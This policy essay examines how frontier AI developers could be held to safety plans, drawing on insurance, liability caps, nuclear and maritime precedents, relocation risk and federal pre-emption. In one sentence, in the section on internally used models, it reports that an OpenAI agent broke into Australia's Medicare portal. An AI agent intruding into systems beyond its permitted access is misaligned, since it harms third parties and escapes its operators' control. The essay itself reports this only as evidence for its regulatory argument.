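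Supporters of openness argue that regulators should count only the risk a release adds to what people can already do. By that standard, the tenth open-weight model with a given ability adds much less risk than the first. This is a good argument against treating every release as an emergency, but the result depends on which existing models the release is compared with. A closed model with strong safeguards doesn't give criminals the same help as one they can download and alter, so its existence doesn't show that an open release adds no risk.

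Comparing each release only with the last one would also hide how much risk has increased overall. Regulators could therefore compare a new model with existing open-weight models, to judge whether delaying it would achieve much, and with a fixed starting point, to judge how much protection society now needs.

### Emergency planning beyond the site fence

In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Local doctors did not know what had poisoned their patients. Two years later, Congress required American companies to tell local emergency planners about the hazardous chemicals they held. Under the Seveso directive, the operator of an upper-tier site must likewise give the authorities the information they need to write an emergency plan for the surrounding area. The authorities must test the plan at least every three years.

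An AI model has no surrounding area, so the people at risk could be anyone who uses vulnerable software or could catch a disease. But the division of work still makes sense, because the developer knows what its model can do and public bodies can organise the response. In its plan, the developer could tell these bodies which new abilities to expect, which defences would help and how soon an open-weight model might catch up.

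Preparation is most practical in cybersecurity. Uren reports that in June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Finding a flaw early helps only if users receive the repair. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could take advantage of the delay between the publication of a repair and its delivery to Firefox users. Software companies can shorten that delay without controlling the model.

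A lead of a few months is too short to prepare many biological defences. The first widely authorised COVID-19 vaccine arrived almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and manufacturing enough doses took much longer. Governments therefore have to start preparing before a dangerous ability appears, for example by stockpiling protective equipment and requiring companies that sell custom-made DNA to screen orders.

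*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) added this kind of preparation, which it calls societal resilience, as a fourth main area of research, partly because misuse of open-weight models is hard to prevent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that many resilience measures are at an early stage or lack systematic evaluation, and that known spending on them is small compared with investment in AI. Developers have limited incentives to fund these measures because they bear only part of the risk they create.

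American nuclear operators pay fees towards federal emergency planning around their plants. The largest AI developers, including those that publish their models' weights, could pay a similar fee, since the public would still need protection after a developer had lost control of the copies.

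## Who pays when the harm may be global and uninsurable?

Emergency planning limits the damage from an accident, but somebody still has to pay for the damage that occurs. In most hazardous industries the operator and its insurer pay first, so both have a financial reason to make the safety plan work. That reason weakens when an accident could cost more than the operator owns, and insurers can't always cover the rest.

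### Why an insurer cares about the safety plan

In April 1865, boilers on the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people. The following year, businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which sold insurance together with regular inspections. If an inspector found a corroded plate, the boiler's owner had to repair it or risk losing coverage. American engineers later drew on the company's standards when they wrote the boiler code of 1915.

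An insurer saves money on every accident it prevents after selling a policy, as the Institute for Law & AI explains. It can charge safer customers less, require customers to pay the first part of any loss, or refuse coverage. American car insurers founded a research institute in 1959 whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026).

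Insurance can also make firms careless, because someone else will pay for their accidents. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent harm outweigh this moral hazard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an early specialist in AI cover, though the company did not fund the research.

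Liability also gives the plan some weight in court. To win a negligence case, a victim must normally show that the firm failed to take reasonable care. In 1932 an American court blamed a tugboat's owner for not fitting a working radio, although most tugboats lacked one. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, use the case to argue that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force, because a court can treat them as evidence of what reasonable care requires. A developer that ignored its own framework would likewise create evidence that anyone suing it could use. This gives developers a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to promise very little in them.

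### A firm with too little to lose

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. If that happens, the developer can lose only what it owns, and victims or taxpayers bear the rest.

| | Society | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $1 trillion | At most $100 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $1 billion | At most $100 million |
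| Yearly gain from halving the risk | $500 million | At most $50 million |

A safeguard that cost $200 million a year and halved the risk would be well worth the money to society, but buying it would leave the developer at least $150 million a year worse off. Lawyers call such a firm "judgment-proof" because a court can't make it pay more than it has. The fines in the state AI laws, at most $3 million per violation, barely change this calculation.

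Managers stand to lose future profits and their reputations as well as their company's present assets, and most of them presumably don't want to hurt anyone. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. But there is evidence that the problem is real for smaller firms. In a 2019 study of Texas oil and gas producers, which Trout cites, Judson Boomhower found that an insurance requirement substantially improved small producers' environmental results.

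Full insurance would solve the problem in theory, because the safeguard would cut a fair premium from $1 billion a year to $500 million, and the developer would gain by buying it. But nobody could sell that policy. Trout estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. American property and casualty insurers hold a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion for all their risks, and this one accident would use up nearly all of it.

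With $20 billion of insurance, the developer and its insurer would together have $120 billion at stake. Their expected loss would be $120 million a year, still only 12% of society's expected loss.

### How the nuclear industry shares the bill

American electricity companies faced a similar gap in the 1950s and were reluctant to build reactors without insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers offered $60 million of cover for each reactor, and the government added $500 million. Together, this was less than a tenth of the property damage in WASH-740's worst case. In 1975 Congress added a pool funded by reactor owners, which gradually replaced the government's share.

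The current figures come from NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, dated July 2025.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site | $500 million |
| Industry pool | Owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, up to about $158 million for each | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $750 million |
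| Anything above that | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The industry's liability therefore stops at a little over $16 billion. Owners pay a yearly premium, averaging about $1.5 million per site, for the first layer, but they owe the pool nothing until an accident exceeds that layer. Even then, they pay in instalments of at most $24.7 million per reactor per year (Congressional Research Service, *Price-Anderson Act*, 2025), so collecting the full amount could take more than six years.

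The nuclear system also simplifies claims. After a sufficiently serious accident, the operator gives up most of its legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence, which is a form of strict liability. Claims also go through the operator's cover even if a supplier made the mistake or a saboteur caused the damage.

During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003.

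### Do the insurers make reactors safer?

American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool that sells the first layer, sends nuclear engineers to inspect the plants. It gives each site a rating that can add a surcharge to the premium. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, reports that these ratings correlate with the NRC's findings and with a safety index from INPO, the industry's own inspection body. Trout also explains that a separate insurer owned by the operators covers damage to the plants themselves and requires its members to belong to INPO.

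The insurers also seem to have been cautious in estimating the risk. A 1981 study found that their premiums implied about one serious accident in 400 reactor-years, while Rasmussen's government study had estimated one in 20,000. Trout considers the insurers' figure more accurate. By the crude worldwide count to 2011, about one in 3,000, the insurers overestimated the risk roughly sevenfold and Rasmussen underestimated it by about as much. Overestimating is much safer for a company that has to set money aside.

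The pool gives operators a reason to watch one another, though the sums are smaller than they look. Suppose each of the other 94 reactors had a one in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that used up the whole pool. The owner of a single reactor could expect to pay:

94 × 1/10,000 × $158 million ≈ $1.5 million a year

Even that is probably too high, because a containment building usually prevents damage on that scale. The pool alone therefore can't explain why operators accepted INPO's inspections.

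### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics call Price-Anderson a subsidy because owners keep the profits from their reactors while the public carries the risk above the cap. Kierans and colleagues point out that capping liability does not reduce the risk of harm. The Japanese government estimated in 2016 that compensation and land cleanup after Fukushima would cost more than $100 billion, at least six times what the American system would provide. Some countries have much lower limits, such as Argentina, where an operator's liability is capped at $80 million, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2026).

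Nobody knows how much the American subsidy is worth. Two economists, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell, estimated in 1990 that it came to more than $20 million a year for each reactor. The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was about $600,000. The subsidy's value depends mostly on the chance of an accident bigger than any the country has had.

Supporters of the act reply that victims are better off with $16 billion they can collect than with an unlimited claim against a bankrupt company. Japan's experience supports them. Japanese law made the owner of the Fukushima plant liable without limit but required it to hold only ¥120 billion of cover, then about $1.5 billion. The company could not pay, and the government took control of it in 2012.

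*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 plan for AI insurance, counts the American government's modest profit from Price-Anderson as a point in the system's favour. This is weak evidence, because no accident has exceeded even the first layer of coverage, and anyone who insures against rare disasters makes money until one happens.

A cap on AI liability would cost the public less than it seems, because bankruptcy already limits what a developer can pay. Trout (2024) proposes a formal cap well above a developer's assets, in exchange for compulsory insurance, and doubts that raising the cap much above $200 billion would make anyone more careful. But for a developer worth $100 billion, a $200 billion cap would change nothing unless an insurer, an industry pool or the government had promised to pay the other $100 billion.

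### Accidents that crossed borders

Industrial accidents can cause harm far beyond the country where they happen, although some writers call them local and treat AI harm as different in kind because it could spread across the world. Fallout from Chernobyl reached most of Europe in 1986, and Britain restricted the sale of sheep from some upland farms until 2012. The Soviet Union had joined no treaty on nuclear liability and paid other countries nothing.

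Oil spills have crossed borders too. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* polluted the coasts of England and France. Governments then agreed on treaties that made tanker owners strictly liable up to a limit, required them to carry insurance, and set up a fund paid for by companies that receive oil. But treaties help only with the harms and countries they cover. In 1979 oil from a Mexican offshore well reached Texas, and the state-owned company responsible claimed immunity from American lawsuits.

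The Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010 cost BP more than $60 billion, although federal law capped most of its liability for damages at $75 million. BP waived the cap, and it could afford the bill because it was one of the largest companies in the world.

Global harm is a matter of degree, but the degree affects who can pay. After a regional disaster, people elsewhere can help through taxes, trade and insurance, but a pandemic or a worldwide software failure leaves few people unaffected. Such harm could also be much harder to trace to one company than an oil slick. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that the parties might not agree on what counts as an "AI incident". An international treaty could settle some of these questions in advance, but probably not quickly. Governments adopted a global convention on extra compensation for nuclear damage in 1997, but it didn't take effect until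 2015.

### What AI insurance covers in 2026

Until recently, ordinary business policies mostly did not mention AI, so they might have covered it by default. Insurers are now moving to exclude it. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, has produced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest excludes injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury such as defamation (Insurance Journal, 2026). The insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed wording that would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose cover for a claim that only alleges it used AI.

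More than 60 American insurers applied to use AI exclusions in 2026, according to Allen, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. Insurers with approval don't necessarily use the exclusions. *The coverage gap* reports that AIG told regulators it had no immediate plans to use them, and in July the Verisk executive who helped write the standard exclusions did not know how many insurers were adopting them. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies by November.

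Most of these exclusions affect businesses that use AI more than the companies that build it. Some insurers have moved in the opposite direction. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026, and Beazley now asks customers how they manage AI before it will cover them, a practice close to that of the boiler insurers. But the new policies have limits of only $25 million to $50 million per customer, so even the largest would cover just one twenty-thousandth of the trillion-dollar accident.

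Frontier developers can buy more than that, though far less than they might need. OpenAI may have had as much as $300 million of cover in 2025, but Semafor notes that accounts of the figure conflicted. Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In October 2026, as it prepared to go public, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

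EconoFact reports that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims instead of relying on insurance. That would help victims, but it wouldn't bring in an outside inspector.

Insurers have good reasons to be cautious. They can usually spread risk because one customer's fire doesn't affect the others, but a flaw in a widely used model could harm thousands of customers at once. They also have no typical loss to base prices on. Allen compares the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada lost over a chatbot's false answer with Anthropic's settlement, which was more than a million times larger.

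The main gap in insurance for catastrophic risk predates the new exclusions. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Developers' safety frameworks deal with many of the same dangers.

### Would strict liability help?

None of the three American state AI laws requires developers to carry liability insurance, and the EU abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025. Several legal scholars want stronger rules, usually starting with strict liability, under which a developer pays for certain harms even if it took reasonable care. Courts would then not have to decide what reasonable care means in a field with few settled standards.

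Trout adds that under negligence rules, an insurer covering the whole industry could benefit from keeping safety standards low, because courts tend to compare a company with its peers. Under strict liability, the insurer saves money only by preventing or limiting harm.

Strict liability doesn't solve the problem of a firm that can't pay. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a way around this in 2024. When a developer causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. In the example, the developer escapes $900 million of society's expected loss each year. If it also has a one in 50 yearly chance of a $1 billion accident of the same kind, the extra damages would have to be:

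$900 million × 50 = $45 billion

After a warning accident, a court could make the developer pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked, which would give it a reason to prevent both. This assumes that a warning accident will probably come first, which is doubtful for biological weapons. The court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. And the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, whereas these would be 45 times the compensation.

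### Compulsory cover and who would provide it

Weil also supports compulsory insurance, but would have it pay only after the developer has used up its own assets, so that the developer always has its own money at risk. Trout supports compulsory insurance too. Trout earlier argued that the main problem was developers' inability to pay, but in a 2025 paper puts more weight on the race for market share, overconfident founders and the temptation to let rivals pay for safety research.

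Trout would require only the few leading developers to buy insurance, including at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes that insurers normally exclude. The developers could not use a "captive", an insurer they own, because a captive has little reason to challenge its parent.

Trout expects ordinary insurers to offer little more than $500 million of cover. Beyond that, developers would have to form a mutual (an insurer they own jointly), or the government would make insurance companies share the risk. At a price of 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. That is twice the developer's own expected loss in the example, so managers would notice it. But the premium would reward prevention only if the insurer could tell which developers were safer.

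Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom Trout quotes as critics, doubt that insurers could make AI companies safer. They point to cyber insurance, where insurers have struggled to judge the security of individual companies. Trout replies that insurers can still set conditions, such as requiring two-step logins, and can charge more to companies that operate on a larger scale. Cyber insurers have also stayed profitable, paying out only about 32% of premiums in 2017 despite two huge attacks. But Trout acknowledges that these profits partly reflect exclusions and low limits, which weakens the defence because an insurer can make money by avoiding a risk without making anyone safer.

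An AI industry pool modelled on the nuclear one would have far fewer members. If seven AI developers replaced the owners of 95 reactors, each would owe about $2.1 billion towards a $15 billion pool, which the largest developers could afford. Covering a trillion-dollar accident would take $143 billion from each, probably while their share prices were collapsing because of the accident. A pool could still pay for a disaster costing a few billion dollars, and it would give rivals a reason to ask about one another's safeguards.

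Only governments could pay for harm above that level. Allen proposes a federal guarantee modelled on the one Congress created for terrorism insurance in 2002, after insurers withdrew cover following the attacks of 11 September 2001. A guarantee could lead developers to take more risks because they expect a rescue, but they may already expect one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that a government could promise help in advance and demand security measures, transparency and premiums in return. The government could then refuse the guarantee to a developer that won't let inspectors in, which it can't do once victims need help.

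## Can AI developers move to escape a safety plan rule?

A government can impose conditions only on developers within its reach, and AI companies can move more easily than most hazardous businesses. A refinery or reactor owner who refuses to comply risks losing the plant.

A refiner can't move its refinery to another country, but it can threaten to close it. In April 2025, Valero said it would stop or cut back refining at Benicia, California, and wrote $1.1 billion off the value of its California refineries. Four months later, the state postponed a planned limit on refiners' profits. An AI developer, by contrast, can copy its model weights to another country in hours.

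### What can move, and how quickly?

| Part of the business | Time needed to move it | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Hours | Security, export controls |
| A training run | Days or weeks | Few other sites have enough spare chips |
| Legal seat | Weeks or months | Taxes, shareholders' approval |
| Staff | Months or years | Visas, families, rival employers nearby |
| Large data centres | Years | Construction, electricity, chip supply |
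| Customers | They stay where they are | |

Companies can move between American states fairly easily. In 2024 Elon Musk announced that SpaceX and X would move their headquarters from California to Texas, citing a Californian law about schools and gender identity. Much of the training of AI models already happens outside California. OpenAI uses a site in Abilene, Texas, and Musk's xAI built its main site in Memphis, Tennessee. A Californian law that covered only models trained in California would have missed much of the industry from the start.

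Leaving the United States is much harder. After American export controls cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, an Austrian minister suggested that the EU explore hosting the company but did not say how (Reuters, *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*). In *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (Toma, 2026), a business consultant replies that Anthropic could move its offices, staff and legal headquarters and still depend on American chips and cloud companies. By Toma's figures, the United States controls about three-quarters of the computing power for frontier AI. A government that controls even one essential input can keep its influence over a company that has left.

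American developers would therefore find it much harder to escape a federal rule than a California one. The EU has few of the data centres but many of the customers.

### How a law reaches a company that can move

A law can apply to companies that develop models in a place, or to companies that sell them there. A developer can escape the first kind of law by working elsewhere, but it has to give up customers to escape the second. Legislators use revenue and computing power to decide which companies are large enough to cover, but these measures don't tie a company to a place.

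Whether California's SB 53 covers a developer depends mainly on the developer's size, measured by compute and revenue. Neither measure is limited to activity in California, so a developer would not escape the law just by moving its headquarters to Texas. But the law does not specify how far outside the state it applies, and courts usually presume that a state does not mean to regulate conduct that happens entirely elsewhere. The law therefore probably does not reach a company with no offices, computers or customers in California.

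New York's RAISE Act uses the same size tests but applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests this limit could protect the act under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening interstate trade. A 2023 Supreme Court decision is encouraging for such laws because it upheld California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though nearly all the pigs came from other states.

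The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, notes that a genuinely open model is exempt from some of the documentation duties, and that Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of its new model, Muse Wonder. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a developer can't avoid the European safety duties for a frontier model by publishing its weights.

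| Law | What brings a developer under it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; over $500 million in revenue for a framework | Cheaply trained models; rich start-ups with little revenue; probably companies with no link to California |
| RAISE Act | The same tests, plus a model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | The same companies, and any model kept out of New York |
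| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the EU market; systemic risk presumed above 10^25 operations | Models that nobody offers in Europe, including those a foreign developer uses only internally |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Operating in interstate or foreign commerce; more than 10^26 operations | Cheaply trained models; in practice, foreign companies with nothing in the US to seize |

Another gap in RAISE concerns distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. The original text covered them, but MultiState reports that the final version does not.

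The gap in European rules for models used only internally matters because agents can cause harm in places where their developer sells nothing. OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, and an agent running inside an American company could similarly damage a European hospital's systems even if no one had offered the model in Europe. A rule based on the place of sale therefore needs a second rule alongside it, in the country where the developer runs its models.

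### Ships that choose their own regulator

For about a century, shipowners have been able to choose their regulator by registering ships in countries to which they have no other connection, a practice known as using a flag of convenience. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's shipping capacity, and a private company in Virginia runs Liberia's register. Countries that compete for registrations have a reason to keep fees low and sometimes to supervise lightly.

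In March 1978 the Liberian-registered tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil. Fourteen European countries agreed in 1982 that each would inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at its ports. Inspectors check a ship against international safety conventions, whatever its flag, and can hold it in port until the owner makes repairs. They also rank flags by how often they detain each country's ships. They inspect ships with poorly ranked flags more often, so an owner who registers in a country with lax oversight faces more delays. Inspectors apply the same standard to ships from countries that never joined a convention, so owners gain nothing by registering there.

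Tanker owners could avoid American safety rules by staying away from American ports. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, Congress increased owners' liability and required tankers visiting American ports to have double hulls, though it gave owners many years to phase out older ships. Shell said in 1990 that it would stop sending its own tankers to most American ports. But other tankers carried the oil, and American imports rose during the 1990s. In 1992 the International Maritime Organization adopted a similar hull rule for new tankers worldwide.

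Port inspections do little about ships that avoid well-run ports. Many tankers in the "shadow fleet", which carries sanctioned Russian and Iranian oil, avoid these ports, and some sail under false flags. These tankers can still spill oil on the coasts they pass.

### Rigs and aircraft

A mobile drilling rig can cross from Norwegian to British waters in days, but it can't operate there until the British authorities accept its safety case. Drilling contractors avoid starting again each time by basing their plans on a shared industry template and adding what each country requires. Similarly, an AI developer could write one framework and add supplements for California, New York and the EU.

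The local regulator still has to do its own checking. The Deepwater Horizon drilled in American waters under the flag of the Marshall Islands. The US Coast Guard inspected foreign rigs less thoroughly than American ones and relied partly on the flag country. The Marshall Islands left most of its inspections to private companies. After the explosion, the Coast Guard's own investigation criticised this arrangement.

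Airlines would struggle to operate if every country had to approve each aircraft separately. Under a 1944 treaty, governments accept one another's certificates as long as the standards for issuing them meet an international minimum. Since 1992, the American regulator has also checked whether other governments supervise their airlines properly. Mexico failed this check in May 2021, and its airlines could not add routes to the United States until September 2023.

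AI regulators have no international minimum standard to support this kind of recognition. They can copy port inspection sooner, because it needs only a country whose customers developers want to reach and officials who can examine the product. The European Commission can already do this for a hosted model by evaluating it and restricting its sale. But an official testing a model through its public service would see little of how the developer trains or uses it, whereas a port inspector can see most of a ship.

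### Have AI developers left, or only threatened to?

No frontier developer appears to have moved its headquarters or training to escape an AI safety law. Companies have often delayed or withheld products in Europe, but mostly because of other laws.

The best evidence comes from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies released 11% of these later in the EU than in the United States, or not there at all, and the figure for the UK was 7%. That makes 68 cases, counting a release held back from both markets twice. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation, usually data protection law, and finds no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any.

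The AI Act has had little time to show an effect. Its duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. GovAI also found that delays had become rarer over time, with none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026.

Outsiders have to infer the reasons for delays from public statements, and companies have an interest in blaming rules they dislike. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that many European policymakers suspect American companies of holding back products to make a political point. The companies say they are being prudent. GovAI's comparison with Britain gives the companies some support. Delays were less common in Britain, where data protection law is similar but regulators have been less aggressive.

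| Case | What the company did | Connection to AI safety law |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks, then returned with changes | None; the dispute was about data protection |
| Llama image models, 2024 | Meta withheld them from the EU | Unclear; Meta blamed unpredictable regulation |
| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | Made EU users wait, with a mid-July target | Unknown |
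| OpenAI in Europe, 2023 | **Threat only:** Sam Altman said it might leave, then said within days that it had no such plans | Direct; he was objecting to the draft AI Act |
| OpenAI in California, 2025 | **Reported talk only:** executives discussed leaving, and the company later promised to stay | None; the dispute was about its corporate structure |

The Grok case comes from Quartz (2026), and GovAI's data does not cover xAI's models. ActuIA interprets Meta's decision as a response to data protection, competition and AI law together, and as a sign that developers can still choose to avoid a region.

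ActuIA also describes a case in which the location of a company's legal seat determined which regulator could fine it. Italy's data regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, but a Rome court overturned the fine in early 2026 because Ireland had become OpenAI's lead regulator in February 2024. The case shows how a company can change its regulator without leaving a market, though it doesn't show that OpenAI chose Ireland to avoid a fine. The EU's AI Act reduces this opportunity by having the Commission supervise general-purpose models.

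Surveys of smaller firms are weaker evidence. *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) describes a trade group's survey in which nearly 60% of small European technology companies said regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44% of American ones. Those companies don't train frontier models, and the figures cover product delays, not relocation.

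In June 2026, American security policy kept new models from Europeans more clearly than any European rule did. American controls applied to Anthropic, and AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first release of a new model to the United States.

### How much can a large market demand?

Suppose a developer has $10 billion in yearly revenue, earns a fifth of it in Europe and keeps half of that fifth after the cost of serving European customers. Leaving Europe would cost it $1 billion a year, so it would not leave to avoid a safety plan that cost $50 million. It might leave if a European rule delayed its releases everywhere and cost it $1.5 billion. It could also do something cheaper than leaving, such as releasing new models in Europe a few months late.

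The developers' behaviour fits this reasoning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU code of practice in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign but kept selling in Europe. None of the laws now in force requires a developer to get permission before a release, so this experience is weak evidence of whether developers would accept a licensing requirement.

European rules can also change what companies do elsewhere, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels Effect". This happens when following the strictest rule everywhere costs less than running separate versions of a product. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI companies still use the terminology of EU data protection law in their privacy policies. The policies showed little influence from the AI Act, and only Mistral, a French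 company, mentioned it explicitly. But a safety law may have little effect on privacy policies, and the study appeared only about three months after the duties began.

Safety plans are well suited to spreading beyond the region that requires them, because a developer that improves its protection of model weights for European regulators protects the same weights for everyone. The developer can more easily limit other measures, such as a delay before release, to one region.

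People who warn that strict rules drive AI abroad sometimes mean that foreign rivals will overtake companies that stay. BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown* quotes Vlasto, of an industry-backed campaign group, as saying that differing state rules will "slow us in the race against China". This could happen even if no company moved, and is more likely the more a rule slows development. Writing and publishing a framework takes staff time but doesn't stop a training run, whereas a six-month licence review could use up a developer's entire lead over its rivals.

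Research suggests that regulation has fairly little effect on where factories are located. In a 2017 review, the economists Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that environmental rules had some harmful effects on trade and plant location, mainly in energy-intensive industries, but these effects were small compared with other influences on production. AI developers can move some of their assets faster than steelmakers, but they depend even more on scarce chips and electricity.

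### One federal rule or many state rules?

A federal law that overrode state laws, known as federal pre-emption, would end the advantage of moving between states, at least if it was as strict as the laws it replaced. In November 2025 President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

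In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law implicitly overrides some state AI rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Butler is right that an executive order can't repeal a state law, but officials can still sue states or withhold money from them.

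Such pressure may work without a court victory. Colorado replaced its broader 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. But legislators had already postponed the original law in 2025, before Trump's order, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

Only Congress can settle the matter by statute, and the main House proposal has changed considerably.

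| Version | What states could no longer do | What they could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Specifically regulate the development of AI models, for three years | Regulate use and deployment |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Impose new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | Apply general laws, protect minors, regulate users and set their own purchasing rules |
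| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Have weaker rules than the federal ones | Keep or add more protective rules |

A summary of the July bill from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois act as targets, even though the word "new" in the bill might seem to exclude existing laws.

In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the June draft would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because of its sweeping preemption.

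Industrial law has precedents both for a single federal rule and for separate state rules. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down several of Washington State's tanker rules, including crew training requirements, because federal law already governed those subjects. Ships visit many states and can't easily change their crews' training at each one. For workplace safety, by contrast, states may run their own programmes if these are at least as effective as the federal one. Under its own programme, California adopted stricter rules for refineries in 2017, five years after a serious fire at Chevron's Richmond plant.

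A model sold nationwide is more like the tanker, so the case for uniform rules on its design or testing is fairly strong. The case is weaker for published plans, because a developer can add a page for one state without changing its model. The current state laws are also close copies of one another. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that they increasingly work as national standards and that the feared patchwork has largely not appeared. Congress could reasonably replace these laws with a federal rule that is at least as demanding, but blocking them before that rule takes effect would leave developers without any duty.

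### Foreign models that arrive as a download

Domestic safety plan rules have the least influence over foreign developers that publish their models' weights. Such a developer may need no office, employees or paying customers in the countries where people use its model. Its model can also fall below the rules' thresholds, as DeepSeek's R1 probably did in Europe and the United States. If a model exceeds the thresholds, a regulator can fine the foreign developer for breaking the rules, but may struggle to collect the money.

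The EU claims the broadest jurisdiction, because a developer that offers weights for download in Europe is placing the model on the European market. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU if its model carries systemic risk, even if the weights are open. If the developer ignores the law, the Commission can try to restrict the model, but it can't restrict copies that people have already downloaded.

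American state laws mostly do not cover the domestic companies that distribute foreign models. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under RAISE. A cloud company in New York could therefore sell access to a powerful foreign model without anyone in the state having to write a safety plan for it.

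Food law covers foreign producers by giving duties to importers. American seafood importers must take steps to verify that foreign processors followed the same planning rules as domestic ones, for example by obtaining the processor's hazard plan or inspecting its plant. European Commission guidelines from 2025 take a similar approach to AI. If a developer has clearly excluded the European market and another company builds the developer's model into a product for that market, the second company counts as the model's provider.

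American law could require large cloud companies to assess a foreign frontier model before offering it and to watch for misuse. Cloud companies that had the weights could run many of the same tests as the developer, though they would not know how the developer had trained the model. This requirement would protect most ordinary customers and reduce the advantage a developer gains by avoiding a safety plan. It would not reach a criminal group running the model on its own computers. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so such a group could soon run a model that matches today's best closed ones.
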